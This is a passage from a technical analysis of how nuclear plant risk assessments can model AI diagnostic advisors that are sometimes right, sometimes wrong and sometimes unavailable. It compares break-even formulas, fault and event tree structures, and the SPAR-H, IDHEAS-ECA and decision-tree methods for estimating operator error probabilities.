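The left side is the chance that the system misleads an operator who was right. The right side is the chance that it rescues one who was wrong. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong drop out, because the advice changes nothing in them. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

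f_w / f_c < (b_w / b_c) × r / (1 − q)

This is the break-even rule of the three-way split with the two conditional HEPs written out. The left side is the odds that the system is wrong, and b_w / b_c is the odds that the operator is wrong. The last factor, r / (1 − q), is the operator's tendency to yield to right advice divided by their tendency to yield to wrong advice.

If the operator yields equally often to right and wrong advice, as one who always obeys does, the factor is 1 and the system helps only if it is more accurate than the operator. If the operator yields ten times as often to right advice, the system helps as long as its odds of being wrong are less than ten times the operator's. An operator who never yields to wrong advice but sometimes yields to right advice would benefit from any system that is ever right.

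For the skilled operators in the 2008 model, the factor is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, so the diagnosis system has to be correct in more than 99.25% of cases.

Novices are harder to help, although they make more mistakes on their own. Their b_c is not printed, but the published result for a novice without aids implies about 0.9865, so they misjudge the situation almost twice as often as skilled operators. Their factor is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, because they accept few corrections and follow most wrong advice. The system must be correct more than 99.42% of the time to help them. Lee and colleagues concluded that the aids helped less-skilled operators more. Their published figures show this at 99.9% reliability, but the formula does not imply it in general.

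### Recalculating the published figures

The third of the seven combinations was the diagnosis system on its own, with analogue indicators and paper procedures. It is the simplest test of the formula because the only other input for the reactor trip is the probability of skipping a procedure step, which is 0.01 in the handbook for a long procedure without check-off lists. The failure probability should therefore be 1 − 0.99 × P(correct assessment).

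Without a diagnosis system, this gives 0.0174 for a skilled operator, which matches the published figure, but the calculated and published figures differ when the system is included.

| Diagnosis system | Skilled, by hand | Skilled, published | Novice, by hand | Novice, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0174 | 0.0174 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 99.9% reliable | 0.0142 | 0.0140 | 0.0200 | 0.0181 |
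| 99% reliable | 0.0187 | 0.0166 | 0.0262 | 0.0221 |
| 95% reliable | 0.0385 | 0.0292 | 0.0537 | 0.0381 |

(The novice value with no system agrees by construction, since the novices' b_c comes from it.)

The formula gives higher failure probabilities than the published table at every reliability level. A 99% reliable diagnosis system slightly helps both groups according to the table, but harms both according to the formula.

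Part of the discrepancy may be an input error. For fixed q and r, each percentage point of wrong diagnoses adds the same amount to the failure probability. With all aids in use, a skilled operator's published failure probability for the reactor trip rises by 0.0045 as reliability falls from 99.9% to 99%, which matches the formula. It should then rise by about 0.020 as reliability falls to 95%, but the published increase is 0.010. A straight line through the first two values reaches the third at 97% reliability, almost to the sixth decimal place, and the novices' values show the same pattern. The calculation probably used 97% where the paper prints 95%.

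If so, the exception in the isolation task disappears. Extending the line to a true 95% gives skilled operators a failure probability of about 0.031 with all aids, which is higher than the 0.0228 they have with none.

An error in the 97% figure would not explain the gap at 99% for the diagnosis system alone. Raising q to 0.7, the value the paper assigns to s, brings the hand calculation within about 2% of the published values for skilled operators. The equivalent change does not reproduce the published values for novices, so this part of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

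The result for the computerized procedures alone is also hard to reconcile with the rest. It implies that an operator with check-off lists skips a step with probability 0.0064, yet the total failure probability with all aids is only 0.0050. This discrepancy affects another of the paper's conclusions, that the combined effect of the aids is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A hand calculation using the paper's stated value of 0.003 for skipped steps gives a combined effect smaller than that sum at 99.9% reliability.

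An analyst can still use the formula, which is sound on its own assumptions, but should recompute any number taken from the published tables.

### What the assumed q and r imply

Setting q and r to the same value is a strong assumption about operators, even though it looks neutral. When a skilled operator with both at 0.5 disagrees with the AI, they follow wrong advice half the time and right advice half the time, so they would do equally well by tossing a coin. The assumed novice does worse than the coin, following wrong advice 70% of the time and right advice 30% of the time. Lee and colleagues describe their model as at the feasibility-study stage and acknowledge that the assumptions strongly affect its results.

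Lee and Seong, in *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems*, tested similar aids on 17 graduate students of nuclear engineering in 2007. The students averaged 0.88 diagnosis errors in eight simulated events without aids and 0.65 with the diagnosis system. If the system was always right, it would have corrected about a quarter of their errors, so r would be roughly 0.26. That is close to the 0.3 assumed for novices, though the sample was small and the system offered a list of faults with degrees of certainty, not a single answer. Lee and Seong reported no condition with wrong advice, so q can't be estimated from their experiment.

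A later model separates two abilities that q and r mix together. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the same three-term formula for people who receive AI recommendations, without the nuclear setting. They treat r as a hit rate and 1 − q as a false-alarm rate, terms from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. From these they calculate two quantities:

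d′ = z(r) − z(1 − q)

c = −½ × [z(r) + z(1 − q)]

The function z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. d′ measures how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, and c measures their reluctance to take advice, whatever its quality. The skilled operators of 2008 have a d′ of zero, the novices have a d′ of about −1.05, and neither group leans towards accepting or rejecting advice.

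Training operators to trust the advisor more raises r but lowers q. Only better discrimination between right and wrong advice can raise both. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, from fields such as medical diagnosis, people who disagreed with the advice accepted it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a break-even factor of 1.7. With the same d′ but no general reluctance, they would accept about 58% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice, and the factor would fall to 1.4. General reluctance therefore reduces what operators gain from a good advisor, but it also lets them tolerate a worse one.

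An advisor can also help operators tell right advice from wrong by stating how confident it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) models a person who weighs an AI's confidence against their own. It finds that a less accurate AI can produce better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Stated confidence would change q and r in the 2008 formula. Suppose an advisor is confident in 90% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones, and operators always follow it when it is confident and never otherwise. Then r is 0.9, 1 − q is 0.2 and the factor is 4.5. For the skilled operator, the required reliability drops from 99.25% to about 96.7%.

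How a control room presents a diagnosis may therefore matter as much as how accurate the diagnosis is. Seung Jun Lee, first author on the 2008 model, has since worked on this problem with Cho. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* describes a module they designed around the question of which diagnostic information to show operators, which they say has been little discussed.

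### Operators who see the advice first

Both q and r apply only if the operator has reached a judgement before the advice arrives. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) define measurable counterparts of q and r in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. In their experiments, people must answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Without the first answer, an experimenter cannot tell whether a person accepted correct advice or already agreed with it.

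When an advisor displays its diagnosis as soon as an alarm sounds, the operator has no chance to form an answer before seeing the advice. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) calls this concurrent assistance. The operator's unaided accuracy, b_c, then describes a judgement that the operator never made, and the advice may affect which indicators the operator looks at. An analyst could keep the formula and take b_c from crews without an advisor, but q and r would then include the effect of seeing the advice early. Estimating H(correct) and H(wrong) directly would be simpler.

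### Outages, crews and time

The 2008 model has no unavailable state, since f_c and f_w add up to 1. Including one would add a term f_u × b_u to the formula, where f_u is the probability that the system is unavailable and b_u is the probability that an operator who has lost the system assesses the situation correctly. As in the three-way split, outages tighten the break-even requirement only if b_u is lower than b_c.

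Multiplying b by f also assumes that the operator and the system make mistakes independently, although both could be relying on the failed pressure sensors in this accident. An analyst who suspects a link can replace the products with joint probabilities, such as the chance that both are wrong in the same accident.

Lee and colleagues modelled a single operator, though they note that a real control room has more than three. A second operator who has not seen the advice could judge the case independently and break the tie when the first operator and the system disagree. Berger and colleagues analyze this arrangement. In the 2008 formula, this means replacing both q and r with the second operator's own accuracy. With b_c at 0.99249 and a 99% reliable system, the chance of a wrong assessment would fall from 0.0075 to about 0.0002.

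That figure assumes that the second operator's errors are unrelated to those of the first operator and the system. In the datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% when it was wrong. The cases that misled the AI were evidently difficult for people too. Two operators in the same control room also share displays and training and talk to each other, so an analyst would need evidence of their independence to justify a figure anywhere near 0.0002.

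The formula also leaves out time. An operator who spends ten minutes disproving a wrong diagnosis counts as a success in the q path, even if the damaged generator has filled with water by then. The analyst can correct this by defining q as the chance of keeping to the right assessment and acting before the time limit, and r as the chance of accepting the correction in time. Both values will then be lower for an accident that leaves the crew five minutes than for one that leaves an hour, even with the same operators and advisor.

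## Does the advice need its own branch, or can a single error probability cover it?

Whether an analyst estimates the conditional HEPs directly or builds them from q and r, they still have to go into the plant's risk model. The analyst can adjust a single HEP, put a fault tree beneath the human failure event, add a branch to the event tree, or use a Bayesian network. All four give the same sequence frequency if the advice affects only whether the crew succeeds, but they can give very different frequencies if wrong advice also changes what happens after the crew fails.

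### Four structures with the same total

The simplest model keeps one HEP and multiplies it by a performance shaping factor for the advisor. In the illustrative tube rupture, the total HEP was 0.01005 with the advisor and 0.01 without it, so the multiplier is 1.005. This multiplier gives the correct total, but it combines two large effects that nearly cancel. If an update halved the rate of wrong advice, the multiplier would fall to about 0.76, and an analyst could not work that out from 1.005 alone.

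Choosing the factor from a rating of the control room is riskier. *Advanced Human-System Interface Risk Analysis Based on Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the ratings that several HRA methods use for displays and controls. In SPAR-H, the levels include "good" and "missing/misleading". An advisor is good in most ruptures and misleading in a few, but the analyst can enter only one rating for the action. If the analyst chose "good" and so used the HEP for correct advice in every rupture, the result would be 0.005, half the true total.

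A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst would place three pairs of events beneath "the crew fails to isolate the damaged generator", each joining one advice state to a crew failure in that state. Multiplying the probabilities within each pair and adding the results gives the weighted sum again. PRA software handles likely successes poorly, so the analyst may prefer to set the probability of correct advice to 1, which raises the total only from 0.01005 to 0.0102.

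The fault tree can also include the causes of wrong advice, such as a failed radiation monitor or outdated data. Park, Chen and colleagues built such a tree for the displays and alarms that prompt operators to shut down a Korean reactor by hand. They calculated a probability of about 0.0009 that these systems would fail to alert the operators and show the plant's condition accurately. Their method uses one HEP when the interface works and another when it has failed or gives wrong information. They did not settle which HRA method should supply the second HEP. An advisor also needs that second HEP split in two, with one value for wrong advice and one for unavailable advice.

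A Bayesian network with only two variables, the advice state and whether the crew fails, also reproduces the weighted sum. An analyst can use the same network to infer causes from effects. With the illustrative numbers, if a crew has failed, the probability that the advice was wrong is about 50%, which could help someone investigating the event. The analyst can add more variables, but the probability tables grow quickly. If the crew's failure depends on three advice states, a right or wrong first assessment, a working or failed monitor, and short or ample time, its table needs 24 entries.

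Levine (2025), in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, built three Bayesian networks, for gathering information, making decisions and taking actions, using data from simulator training, published research and expert knowledge. In a case study of an external flood, the networks supplied error probabilities to fault trees and to a tree of crew responses. An analyst can therefore use a Bayesian network inside the other structures as well as in place of them.

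### When wrong advice changes the accident

A crew that isolates a healthy generator on wrong advice commits an error of commission and loses a generator it needs for cooling. In a plant with two generators, only the damaged one remains. The crew may also believe it has dealt with the rupture.

He, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Errors of Commission in HRA*, distinguish slips, in which a person intends the right action but does the wrong one, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. They expect operators to recover less often from mistakes, because operators who make them misunderstand the situation. Following wrong advice is usually a mistake in this sense.

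The effect on the calculation depends on what comes next. Let R be the probability that a crew that has failed to isolate the generator in time also fails to recover, for instance by cooling the plant down before the emergency water runs out. The probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = p(correct) × H(correct) × R(correct) + p(wrong) × H(wrong) × R(wrong) + p(unavailable) × H(unavailable) × R(unavailable)

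If R is the same in all three states, it factors out, and the analyst can multiply it by a single blended HEP. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that R is 0.1 for a crew that was only late and 0.5 for one that isolated a healthy generator, and that every crew that failed on wrong advice had isolated a healthy generator.

| Advice | Crew fails to isolate in time | Recovery then fails | Both fail |
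|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00485 | 0.1 | 0.000485 |
| Wrong | 0.00500 | 0.5 | 0.002500 |
| Unavailable | 0.00020 | 0.1 | 0.000020 |
| Total | 0.01005 | | 0.003005 |

An analyst who used the blended HEP with an R of 0.1 would get 0.001005, a third of the correct answer. For a crew that has no advisor and fails only by being late, the probability of an unrecovered accident is 0.001. The advisor that looked neutral therefore triples that probability. To break even, it would have to be right about 500 times for each time it was wrong, compared with 98 when the analysis stopped at the first failure. Even if only half the misled crews isolated a healthy generator and the rest were late, the advisor would still double the probability.

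This does not yet prove that the advice needs its own branch, because the two outcomes differ by what the crew did, and a crew without an advisor can also pick the wrong generator. The analyst could instead give the event tree three branches for whether the crew picks the right generator in time, acts too late, or picks the wrong generator. In the example, acting too late has a probability of 0.00505 and picking the wrong generator has a probability of 0.005, each already summed over the advice states. The final result is again 0.003005, with no branch for advice.

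The UK nuclear regulator makes a similar distinction in guidance that He and colleagues quote. Actions that change the course of an accident because of a misdiagnosis normally belong in the event tree, while switching off a system unnecessarily normally belongs in that system's fault tree. Isolating the wrong generator would therefore go in the event tree, and stopping one emergency pump on wrong advice would go in the fault tree for the pump's system.

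He and colleagues allow an analyst to add the probability of an error of commission to the existing HEP if the error changes neither the model's logic nor the chances of later failures. Otherwise, they expect the logic to need changing. Few plants may be ready for this, since only four of the 17 organizations that answered their survey question about such errors during accidents modelled the errors and their consequences explicitly. Seven considered the errors when estimating HEPs, though it was unclear whether they included the consequences, and six left the errors out.

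Part of the difficulty is that operators could take almost any wrong action. CESA, a method from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, narrows the search by listing the actions that procedures require and looking for scenarios in which each could seem necessary when it isn't. An analyst could start in the same way from an advisor's recommendations if they form a fixed set. A language model that writes free text has no such set unless its designers restrict what it can recommend.

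### A Korean method for missing information

Analysts made HEPs depend on the quality of the crew's information before anyone proposed AI advisors. In *Condition-based Human Reliability Assessment for Digitalized Control Room*, Kang, Eom and colleagues (2005) studied Korean plants in which one digital system starts the safety equipment and raises the related alarms. Kang and Jang (2006) presented the method in a journal article, *Application of condition-based HRA method for a manual actuation*.

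Operators in these plants can start the equipment by hand if the automatic signal fails. Their HEP therefore matters in the PRA mainly when the automatic system has already failed. That failure may also have disabled the alarms, and if sensors caused it, the crew may have lost the readings too. But conventional analyses used an HEP for a crew with all its alarms and readings.

The condition-based method keeps a single human error event in the fault tree. The analyst groups the possible conditions and estimates a human error probability (HEP) for each group. Software solves the tree and lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would defeat the signal. In each combination, a rule replaces the human error event with the HEP that fits the other failures. For example, if the automatic system has failed but the sensors work, the operator has readings but no alarms,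 so the rule uses the HEP for that condition.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on two signals. One starts auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply to a steam generator, when the water level is low. The other shuts down the reactor after a small loss of coolant. They assumed that operators would have 30% of the normal diagnosis time left if they had lost the alarms, and 10% if they had also lost the readings. They then took HEPs from a published curve that relates error to time.

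| HEP used for the operator | Probability that the feedwater signal fails | Probability that the shutdown signal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One value, all information present | 2.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.51 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One value, alarms lost | 9.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.22 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One value, alarms and readings lost | 3.06 × 10⁻³ | 8.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Value matched to each combination | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the feedwater signal, the conventional HEP understates the failure probability almost fiftyfold, and neither of the other single values matches the conditioned result. For the shutdown signal, a single HEP matches almost exactly, provided it is the HEP for lost alarms. That signal depends on several different measurements, which are very unlikely to be lost together, so one condition accounts for nearly all the failures. Changing the assumed HEPs would change the size of these gaps but not the reason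 for them.

The same test applies to an advisor. A single HEP is a good approximation if one advice state dominates the total and the analyst uses the HEP for that state. In the illustrative tube rupture, correct and wrong advice each contribute about half of the total, so neither conditional HEP is a good approximation on its own. The dominant state may also not be the most common one, so an analyst who chose the HEP for correct advice because the advice is correct 97% of the time would repeat the conventional mistake.

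The substitution rule could carry over as well. It would insert H(wrong) if a cut set contained a failed radiation monitor known to mislead the advisor, and H(unavailable) if it contained a failed server. But an advisor can also be wrong while all the hardware works. No equipment failure would then trigger the rule, so the analyst would have to add "wrong advice" to the fault tree as a separate event. Substitution also changes only the probability of the human error, not its consequences, so it cannot represent the isolation of a healthy generator. Kang and colleagues left such errors of commission out of their calculations.

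### What fire analysis does with false information

Fire can blank instruments, but burning cables can also produce false readings and alarms, which makes fire a closer precedent for wrong advice. The main guidance is the *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines*, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US industry research body, wrote with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2012.

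If the instruments are intact, the analyst starts from the ordinary HEP and reassesses it for other effects of the fire, such as delays. If the fire removes every cue for an action, the guidelines treat the action as impossible and set its HEP to 1. This rule is too severe for the loss of an AI advisor, because the crew still has alarms and procedures.

For false cues, the guidelines introduce the "undesired action", a well-meant response that makes the accident worse. In one example, a false alarm indicates that a cooling-water pump's motor has tripped. The operators lock the pump out, and the plant loses one train of cooling until they restart the pump. The analyst gives this action an HEP of 1 and changes the PRA so that the pump is unavailable.

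EPRI and NRC allow the analyst to represent the error and its recovery as one event or two. With two events, the first is the operators following the false cue, and the second is their failure to recover. The first has a probability of 1 unless the analyst can justify less. For the tube rupture, the analyst would assume that every misled crew goes to the wrong generator, and then estimate how many notice in time. If half do, H(wrong) is 0.5, as in the earlier example. The analyst needs evidence about how crews discover and correct the mistake, but not about how often they accept wrong advice. As a third option, the analyst can treat the resulting change in the equipment as if the fire had caused it directly, and model only the recovery as a human action.

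The guidelines also let an analyst leave out an undesired action as too unlikely if only false readings on several redundant channels, or on several different measurements, would prompt it. One instrument that disagrees with three others should make operators suspicious. This reasoning does not transfer easily to an AI advisor, which may combine many measurements into one recommendation. A single software error could produce a recommendation that the crew mistakes for the agreement of many instruments.

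A separate rule transfers better to AI advice. It excludes actions that the procedures require operators to verify first, as long as the verification would work in that fire. If the procedure tells the crew to compare the water levels in all the generators before closing any valves, and the advisor doesn't affect those displays, wrong advice is less likely to do harm. The analyst would still have to show that crews perform the check properly after the advisor has given them an answer.

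EPRI and NRC expect operators early in an accident to concentrate on the readings and alarms that their emergency procedures name. So adding the advisor to those procedures would probably raise the share of crews that follow it, whether it is right or wrong.

### Do existing HRA methods need new structure?

Bye accepts that digital instruments and automation can create new ways for operators to fail, but doubts that AI adds any more. In his view, the operator's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers implemented it. A crew that accepts a wrong diagnosis makes the same error whether the diagnosis came from a rule-based program or a neural network. Lee and colleagues' 2008 formula partly supports him. They wrote it for a fault diagnosis system, but an analyst could use it for a language model by changing only the inputs.

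By contrast, Nuclear AI Wiki argues that SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA all need extending before they can handle an AI advisor. Its argument is strongest for SPAR-H. That method can include the AI's reliability and the operators' trust as extra multipliers, but it models dependency only between successive human actions. According to the wiki, it therefore cannot handle an operator's response that depends on both an earlier action and the AI's recommendation.

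The case is weaker for IDHEAS-ECA. The wiki places automation bias under decisionmaking, alert fatigue under detection, and confusion about the AI's mode under understanding. All three functions already exist in the method, as Bye would predict. The wiki also places failures to reconcile the operator's view with the AI's advice under teamwork. This fits less well, because that function in the NRC's 2022 version covers coordination between separate teams, not between a crew and a tool in the same room.

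Analysts using ATHEANA, an NRC method, search for error-forcing contexts, situations that make an unsafe action likely. The wiki proposes adding scenarios in which the AI makes the wrong action look correct. Since ATHEANA analysts already look for misleading situations, this seems to add an item to their search rather than a new structure.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one. The first is to estimate how a crew behaves in a given situation, and Bye has good reason to think that human-centred methods can still do this. The second is to represent how often each situation occurs and what follows from it. The wiki is right that the calculation must include the possibility of correct or wrong advice, but the PRA can do this without any change to the HRA method. Bye's position would weaken if language models made errors that crews found unusually hard to recognize, and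 he notes that these models have a "completely different potential for hallucinating" from other machine learning. Such errors would certainly raise H(wrong), and an analyst might also need new performance shaping factors to explain why.

### The cost of adding branches

Every branch multiplies the sequences and needs more numbers, which is the practical objection to a split. Five advised actions with three advice states each would produce 243 combinations, unless several actions share one state. Kang and colleagues faced the same problem with sensors and judged that a model of every combination would be impractically large. For a signal that depends on n measurements, they reduced 2ⁿ possible conditions to n + 1 by counting how many measurements remained and ignoring which ones. An analyst could similarly merge kinds of wrong advice that lead to the same action and that the crew is about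 equally likely to notice.

The extra detail may also have little effect on the plant's overall risk. In another calculation, Kang and colleagues raised the HEPs for four safety signals by factors of 17 to 96, and the core damage frequency rose by only 3% to 7%. The operators backed up automatic systems for these signals, so their failures rarely mattered. In a tube rupture, the operators have to isolate the damaged generator themselves, so their HEP matters more.

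A single human error probability (HEP) makes most sense if someone can measure it directly. If enough crews worked through realistic ruptures with an advisor that made mistakes at its usual rate, their overall failure rate would be the total HEP, and the analyst would not need the separate terms. But if the advice were wrong in 1% of cases, 300 trials would include only about three with wrong advice. The measured rate would also apply only to that version of the advisor and that mix of accidents.

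Some process plants use risk models that allow only one failure probability per safeguard. Layer of protection analysis, a common method in the chemical industry, multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical values of 0.1 for operators responding to alarms and 0.01 for a control loop. An AI advisor affects the plant only through the operators, so the two form one safeguard. Counting the advisor as a separate safeguard with a failure probability of 0.01 would wrongly lower the combined figure to 0.001. The analyst can work out their combined failure probability from the three-way split without changing the rest of the model.

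The lack of data is harder to avoid. A three-way split needs two branch probabilities and three HEPs. The ordinary model needs only one HEP, but that figure still depends on the same unknowns. An analyst who keeps an HEP of 0.01 after the advisor arrives has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the benefit of correct advice exactly offsets the harm from wrong advice and outages. Writing out the terms lets a reviewer challenge each one. Wen also describes credal networks, a variant of Bayesian networks that accepts a range for each probability. Using a range from 0.001 to 0.1 for p(wrong) would at least show how little can be concluded from the result.

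An analyst can limit the extra work by calculating the split in a separate worksheet and entering only the totals in the PRA. If wrong advice can lead to a different accident, the event tree also needs a branch for the crew's wrong action. The advice needs its own branch only if it also affects the sequence in another way, for example when an AI system that identified the wrong generator later guides the recovery.

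## Can existing human reliability methods supply the conditional error probabilities?

The analyst needs an error probability for each advice state, whichever structure they choose. HRA methods give error probabilities for crews with good displays, missing readings and misleading instruments, and an analyst could use these for correct, unavailable and wrong advice, respectively. One task, working out which steam generator has the broken tube, is enough to compare the results. The comparison leaves out closing the valves.

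### SPAR-H

SPAR-H multiplies its starting HEP for diagnosis, 0.01, by 0.5 if displays and controls are good, 1 if they are nominal, 10 if they are poor and 50 if information is missing or misleading. Treating correct advice as a good display gives an H(correct) of 0.005, and treating wrong advice as a misleading display gives an H(wrong) of 0.5. A crew left with ordinary alarms and procedures has an H(unavailable) of 0.01. The illustrative example used the same three values, so it was effectively a SPAR-H calculation.

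The value for unavailable advice could be much higher. SPAR-H puts missing and misleading information at the same level, so an analyst who counts a lost advisor as missing information would give the crew an HEP of 0.5, the same as for misleading advice. If the plant simplified its other displays when it installed the advisor, the "poor" level might fit better, and the HEP would be 0.1.

Multiplying can also push the result above 1. Suppose the crew has a misleading display (50), high stress (2) and a moderately complex diagnosis (2). The multipliers come to 200, and 200 × 0.01 is 2. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula, in which M is the product of the multipliers:

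HEP = 0.01 × M / [0.01 × (M − 1) + 1]

With M at 200, H(wrong) is 0.67. The same stress and complexity would raise the unaided crew's HEP from 0.01 to 0.04.

Boring and Blackman, at Idaho National Laboratory, note that some SPAR-H factors have multipliers for better-than-normal conditions, which allow good advice to lower the human error probability. The multipliers come largely from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook, and the data behind the handbook's values are hard to trace.

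### IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA gives each mental function its own failure probability. If nothing makes the diagnosis harder than usual, the NRC sets the probabilities at 0.0001 for detection and 0.001 each for understanding and decisionmaking. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

HEP = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0021

This is both the HEP of the unaided crew and H(correct). The weights for displays, training and similar factors can raise an HEP but cannot lower it. An advisor modeled with these numbers can therefore make the crew's HEP worse but never better than it would be without the advisor.

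An analyst can get around this by assuming that the unaided crew faces a difficulty that correct advice removes. For example, the method assigns an error probability of 0.01 to understanding when a diagnosis has several possible answers. The unaided HEP is then about 0.011, and correct advice returns it to 0.0021 if the advice reduces the diagnosis to a simple check.

Correct advice can also lower the HEP by saving time, because IDHEAS-ECA includes the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. Suppose the crew has exactly 30 minutes, and the time an unaided crew needs is normally distributed with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. The unaided crew then runs out of time in 2.3% of cases. If correct advice cuts the mean to 15 minutes, this figure falls to 0.13%, and the overall HEP falls from about 0.025 to 0.0035. Wrong advice also takes up time, so the analyst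 should lengthen the misled crew's times.

For unavailable advice, the nearest entry is for the failure of a primary source of information when a less detailed one remains. Its values are 0.005 for understanding and 0.005 for decisionmaking, which give an HEP of about 0.010, five times that of the unaided crew. The HEP rises to 0.098 if the analyst judges that the crew has lost a small part of its key information, and to 0.36 if key information is missing altogether.

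Wrong advice fits several entries, and the choice among them changes H(wrong) by a factor of 20.

| How the analyst classifies wrong advice | Understanding and decisionmaking, each | H(wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has a bias towards a wrong strategy | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| The source could be unreliable, and the crew probably knows it | 0.05 | 0.098 |
| Key information is highly uncertain | 0.1 | 0.19 |
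| Key information is misleading | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Misleading, and no guidance tells the crew to look for confirmation | 0.3 × 30, capped at 1 | 1 |

The value of 0.51 is based on the assumption that wrong advice can cause separate errors in understanding and decisionmaking. If a crew only carries its misunderstanding into the decision, the analyst should count the 0.3 once, and H(wrong) is about 0.30.

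The weight of 30 in the last row is questionable. It applies when the procedures do not tell the crew to seek confirming data. If the crew only lacks the habit of checking its own and each other's work, the weight for the same two functions is 1.15. An operator who accepts wrong advice without looking at the water levels could fit either description.

The NRC took most of these values from IDHEAS-DATA, its collection of human error data, which it plans to expand. Where studies showed that a factor was harmful but gave no usable numbers, the NRC entered a placeholder weight of 1.1. One placeholder covers a control system that does not behave as intended under special conditions, which nearly describes an AI system facing an accident unlike its training data.

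### The cause-based decision trees

EPRI published the cause-based decision tree method in 1992, and the fire guidelines it later wrote with the NRC reproduce the trees. There are eight, one for each way a diagnosis can go wrong, such as missing a reading or skipping a procedure step. The analyst answers a few yes-or-no questions in each tree and adds up the resulting probabilities. The tree for misleading information stops at the first "yes":

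| Question | Error probability if yes |
|---|---|
| Do the cues read as the procedure states? | Negligible |
| Does the procedure warn that a cue may differ? | 0.003 |
| Have the operators practised with this misleading cue in a simulator? | 0.01 |
| Should their general training let them recognize that the cue is wrong? | 0.1 |
| None of these | 1.0 |

The guidelines give an example that applies to the tube rupture. A radiation monitor on a closed-off steam line may read normal even though the tube has broken. Operators close off steam lines so often that the analyst can expect any licensed operator to know this, which makes the probability at most 0.1. The analyst gives no credit for general knowledge of an oddity that appears only in very special circumstances.

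Wrong advice has no effect if the tree is read literally. If the advisor names the wrong generator while every gauge reads as the procedure states, the answer to the first question is "yes". For the advice to count, the analyst has to treat it as a cue, which is easiest to defend if the plant's procedures include the advisor.

The later questions then have to make sense for an AI advisor. A warning might instruct the crew to confirm that they have the right generator by checking that its water level is rising before they close any valves. If the operators had no relevant training, that warning alone would lower H(wrong) from 1.0 to 0.003, and such a large reduction is hard to believe. A general notice that the AI can make mistakes should not lower H(wrong) at all, because it doesn't specify which reading to doubt or what to do about it.

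In the best case, the other trees leave a probability of about 0.001 that the crew misses the relevant procedure step. This HEP applies both to a crew with correct advice and to a crew that never had an advisor, and IDHEAS-ECA also gives the two crews equal HEPs.

The method also allows for recovery. If the crew has at least 15 minutes, the analyst can count a review by the shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the crew. The review multiplies the error probability by roughly 0.05 if the advisor's judgement depends little on the crew's, and by 0.5 if it depends heavily. If the advisor reads the same recommendation on the same screen as the crew, the multiplier should be closer to 0.5.

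### The three methods side by side

The table uses the misleading-information entries in SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA, and the general-training branch of the decision tree. The totals again assume that the advice is correct 97% of the time, wrong 1% of the time and unavailable 2% of the time.

| | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew that never had an advisor | 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.001 |
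| H(correct) | 0.005 | 0.0021 | 0.001 |
| H(wrong) | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| H(unavailable) | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Total HEP with the advisor | 0.0101 | 0.0073 | 0.0020 |
| Total relative to the unaided crew | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The same advisor is neutral in SPAR-H, doubles the failure probability in the decision trees and more than triples it in IDHEAS-ECA. The treatment of wrong advice explains little of this disagreement. SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA give almost the same H(wrong), but SPAR-H assigns the unaided crew a higher failure probability and is the only one of the three methods that directly credits good information. In the other two, no advisor could offset the failures added by its wrong advice unless the analyst identified a difficulty that correct advice would remove.

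The choice of branch in the decision tree affects the total more than the choice of method does. The total is about 3% above the unaided crew's with a procedural warning, but 11 times as high with no warning and no relevant training.

An analyst should also take all the values from one method. Comparing SPAR-H's 0.01 for an unaided crew with the decision trees' 0.001 for H(correct) would make the advisor appear to cut the error probability tenfold, when the entire difference came from switching methods.

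### Is wrong advice like a misleading gauge?

All of these values for H(wrong) assume that a crew responds to persuasive wrong advice as it would to a misleading instrument. There are good reasons to think this is too pessimistic. A crew with a misleading gauge has lost part of its evidence. If only the advisor is wrong, all the gauges are still accurate, and they show the water rising in the damaged generator while the advisor recommends isolating another one. Operators can also ask an advisor for its reasons and check them against the panels, whereas a gauge gives only a reading. If the advisor cites a radiation alarm that never sounded, the operators have found the error.

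On the other hand, operators know how gauges fail. A gauge typically sticks, drifts or goes to one end of its scale, and crews can train for that. According to the NRC guidelines, some plants list the instruments that a fire in a given location makes suspect. An analyst may assume that the crew will distrust a listed instrument unless a factor such as time pressure keeps them from checking it. A plant probably could not draw up such a list for a language model, because the model's mistakes do not depend on where cables run.

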